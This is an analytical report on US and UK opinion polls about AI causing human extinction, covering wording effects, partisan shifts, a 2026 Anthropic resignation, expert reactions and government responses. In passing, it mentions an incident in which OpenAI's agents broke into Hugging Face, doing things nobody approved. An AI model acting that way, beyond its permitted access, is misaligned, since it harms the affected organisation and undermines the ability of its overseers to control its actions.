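In April 2023, soon after FLI's letter calling for a pause, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 per cent.

Concern did not rise steadily after that. The total was 43 per cent when YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the question in November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a total of 36 per cent from a survey of 1,110 adults a year later.

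The later increase in concern was mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

Several organisations polled Americans in September 2026, during a public row about AI. The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22 per cent saw very little risk or none.

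CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and most wanted to slow development but not stop it. The worry was about harm, which is much broader than extinction. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

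None of this means that most Americans expect AI to kill them. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) took its headline figure from *Politico*'s total, but two-fifths of the people in that total had chosen "moderate". That could mean a 40 per cent chance or a 5 per cent chance, the usual answer from AI researchers. *Politico*'s question also had no deadline, and answers depend heavily on the period specified. When YouGov asked in 2023 about the end of humanity from any cause, 18 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years and 51 per cent within a thousand.

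### How wording changes the answer

Some readers suspected that YouGov's first poll in April 2023 had frightened people before it asked about extinction, because an earlier question mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens without asking that question first, and added the option to answer that extinction by AI was impossible. Ten per cent chose that answer, but the share who were concerned about extinction was again 46 per cent.

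YouGov also asked about a six-month pause in some AI development, and support varied little across three slightly different versions of the question. It was 57 per cent when the question gave no arguments, 61 per cent when it mentioned the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60 per cent when it also mentioned their critics.

It matters much more whether pollsters ask people what concerns them or what they think is likely. A person can be very concerned about something improbable because it would be so terrible, or can expect something and stay calm. In the second poll, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction in both ways. These are six of them:

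| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned | Think it at least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| An act of God | 42% | 62% |
| A global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

Many people evidently thought that God might end the human race but were not worried about it. The last row is a reason to read the others with caution. A quarter of Americans say they are concerned about aliens, so some of the concern about AI is probably just as shallow.

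Naming a cause also makes people more worried. When YouGov asked about human extinction in general, 43 per cent were concerned, but when it then asked about extinction by nuclear weapons, 66 per cent were. This is illogical, an example of what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, because anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons should also fear extinction in general. A pollster who asks only about AI will therefore get a higher figure than one who lets people think of dangers for themselves.

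The figures for AI fall sharply when people have to choose between dangers. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an August 2025 poll in which 1,128 citizens picked up to three likely causes of extinction. Only 16 per cent picked AI, while 55 per cent picked nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 2 per cent aliens. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group with ties to effective altruism, asked 2,444 American adults for the single most likely cause, and 4 per cent chose AI.

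Either 4 per cent or 73 per cent of Americans can be said to take the danger seriously, depending on the survey question and the year.

Britons have answered the three-choice question for longer. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that 5 per cent picked AI in 2016, 7 per cent in February 2022 and 17 per cent in mid-2023, just after the CAIS statement. But the share who expected humanity to go extinct in their lifetime did not rise.

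### Likely, but not a priority

Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the American magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

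That leaves about 2 per cent who thought extinction likely and also made AI a priority. Most voters who cared a lot about AI must therefore have been thinking of something else, perhaps jobs.

People who tell pollsters that AI is likely to end humanity, but vote on other issues, are not necessarily indifferent to the risk. Some may think it will happen in 300 years, or that politicians can do nothing about it, and sensibly vote on the price of food. Others may have answered "likely" without having thought about it much. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then change very quickly.

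Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't seem to explain the fear. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63 per cent of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 per cent of those who never did. Age may explain part of this gap, since adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65. Many people also fear AI in general but like the AI they use. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults from 23 to 27 October and found that 58 per cent had used a chatbot. Of these users, 85 per cent called chatbots helpful, though 59 per cent of the whole sample thought they saw AI-made material online too often.

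### A resignation at Anthropic

The row began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his posts, in which he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

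Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon thought Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible company. Coxon told CNN the next day that the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent frightened him more than what the models could already do.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Two days later his reply had 40 million views, and the post he endorsed had 24 million.

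Geoffrey Hinton then told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10 per cent was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Later that week Amodei published an essay urging the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed it.

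These people's claims differed. Coxon described what his colleagues believed, Hubinger gave a probability, and Christiano was quoted on losing control, which people might survive. Reporters tended to blur the differences. Zeteo listed "9 AI Experts Warning It Could Kill Us All Very Soon", but one of the nine, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had written that he did not know how likely literal extinction was.

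### Why did people listen this time?

Far more people heard the warning from Coxon than had ever heard it from CSER, though it was hardly new and he revealed no secret experiment. Yudkowsky had been giving the same warning for two decades, and Hubinger had worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic.

His job probably helped. In 2012 a reporter could suggest that a philosopher and an astronomer had been watching too many films, but that is harder to say of someone who has spent three years training the models. He had also given up a very well-paid post, whereas an academic who founds a centre gains a post. Drake Thomas, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his shares in the company for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. Zeteo was sceptical and asked whether he would feel the same once the company went public.

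The audience had also changed. When CSER opened, nobody could talk to the kind of AI system it worried about. By 2026 most Americans had used one, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier. A resignation, which happens on a particular day and involves someone who is angry, is also easier to report than a research programme.

Nobody has tested which of these mattered most. The British polls fit the idea that products and insiders persuade people better than academic centres do. The share who picked AI rose by only two percentage points from 2016 to early 2022, while the centres were issuing warnings, but by ten in the 15 months that included the release of ChatGPT and a statement signed by company bosses. However, the centres had spent the earlier years developing the arguments that the insiders later used, and one centre organised the statement.

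People can also pay attention to a warning without being persuaded by it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 53 per cent of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. None of the September polls repeated a question about extinction asked just before Coxon resigned, so they cannot show how many minds he changed.

In *Politico*'s poll, about half of respondents believed that AI leaders meant their warnings about the danger, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. But 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the same leaders. The two findings are compatible, since a person can believe that a company boss is frightened and still not want that boss in charge.

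### What governments have said

On 14 September, while Public First was still polling for *Politico*, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In the poll, 60 per cent of people who had voted for him in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters, though many of his voters had probably answered before they heard his remark.

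Trump then moved some way towards admitting that AI needs careful handling, but hardly at all towards a law that would require it. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

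British leaders have been more willing to sound worried. In 2023, after the CAIS statement, Rishi Sunak said he wanted people "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this". Andy Burnham, his successor but one, went further in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November 2026. Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. He wants Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and accidents.

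Burnham's warning about self-improving AI is close to Coxon's, but a government could sign the compact without accepting the warning. Independent checks are useful against fraud, faulty medical advice and cyber-attacks as well as extinction. The same is true of the "mandatory safeguards" and testing that Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, has demanded, according to Common Dreams. A statement is also much easier to make than a law. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill on AI, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September.

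The public makes the same distinction. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, about three times the share of voters who had told *The Argument* that extinction was likely. More respondents were worried about people using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 per cent). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many felt the same about protecting workers.

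Most people who support oversight do so for reasons other than the risk of extinction. Campaigners therefore overread the polls when they cite this support as proof that people fear extinction. These other reasons also mean that sceptics who refute the extinction argument have not refuted the case for oversight.

### Does belief count as evidence?

More people believe in the danger now than in 2012. Whether this is evidence that the danger is real depends on how they came to believe in it.

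Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a danger is real, and that any one observer who studies it is twice as likely to raise the alarm if it is real as if it is not. If ten observers study it separately and all raise the alarm, the odds double ten times and the probability rises to about 51 per cent. If one observer studies it and the other nine repeat what they heard, the odds double only once and the probability is about 0.2 per cent, although an opinion poll would show the same result in both cases.

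The researchers who backed Coxon said they already held these views, so they were not simply copying him. But their agreement is only partly independent, because they work in the same few companies and have read many of the same arguments, some of which came from MIRI. Colleagues who disagreed also had less reason to reply. The posts are therefore very good evidence for his claim that people who build AI are afraid of it, but much weaker evidence that the fear is justified.

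The break-in at Hugging Face gave everyone a reason to change their minds, at least about whether AI agents will do things that nobody approved. The public's alarm about it is not further evidence, so someone who has already taken the break-in into account should not raise their estimate of the risk again because millions of other people found it alarming.

Most members of the public have no independent information about superintelligence, so their opinions largely reflect which warnings have reached them and whom they trust. The political split suggests this. Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023 but 17 percentage points apart in 2026. Both were living with the same technology, so at least one group must be responding to something other than the evidence. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in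 another poll, conducted from 18 to 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

Official statements should likewise be judged by what they add. A government that tests AI models itself, or has intelligence that others lack, can add something new if it explains what it found. A leader who repeats a company's warning or calls it a hoax adds almost nothing.

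Public opinion counts for much more on how much risk to accept, and for whose benefit, because people can decide that without understanding neural networks. Even if AI researchers are right that there is about a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe, their expertise does not entitle them to decide whether that chance is worth taking. People who would be affected by the result have as much right to an opinion as anyone who works at an AI company. Most Americans say they would accept slower progress in return for safety checks.
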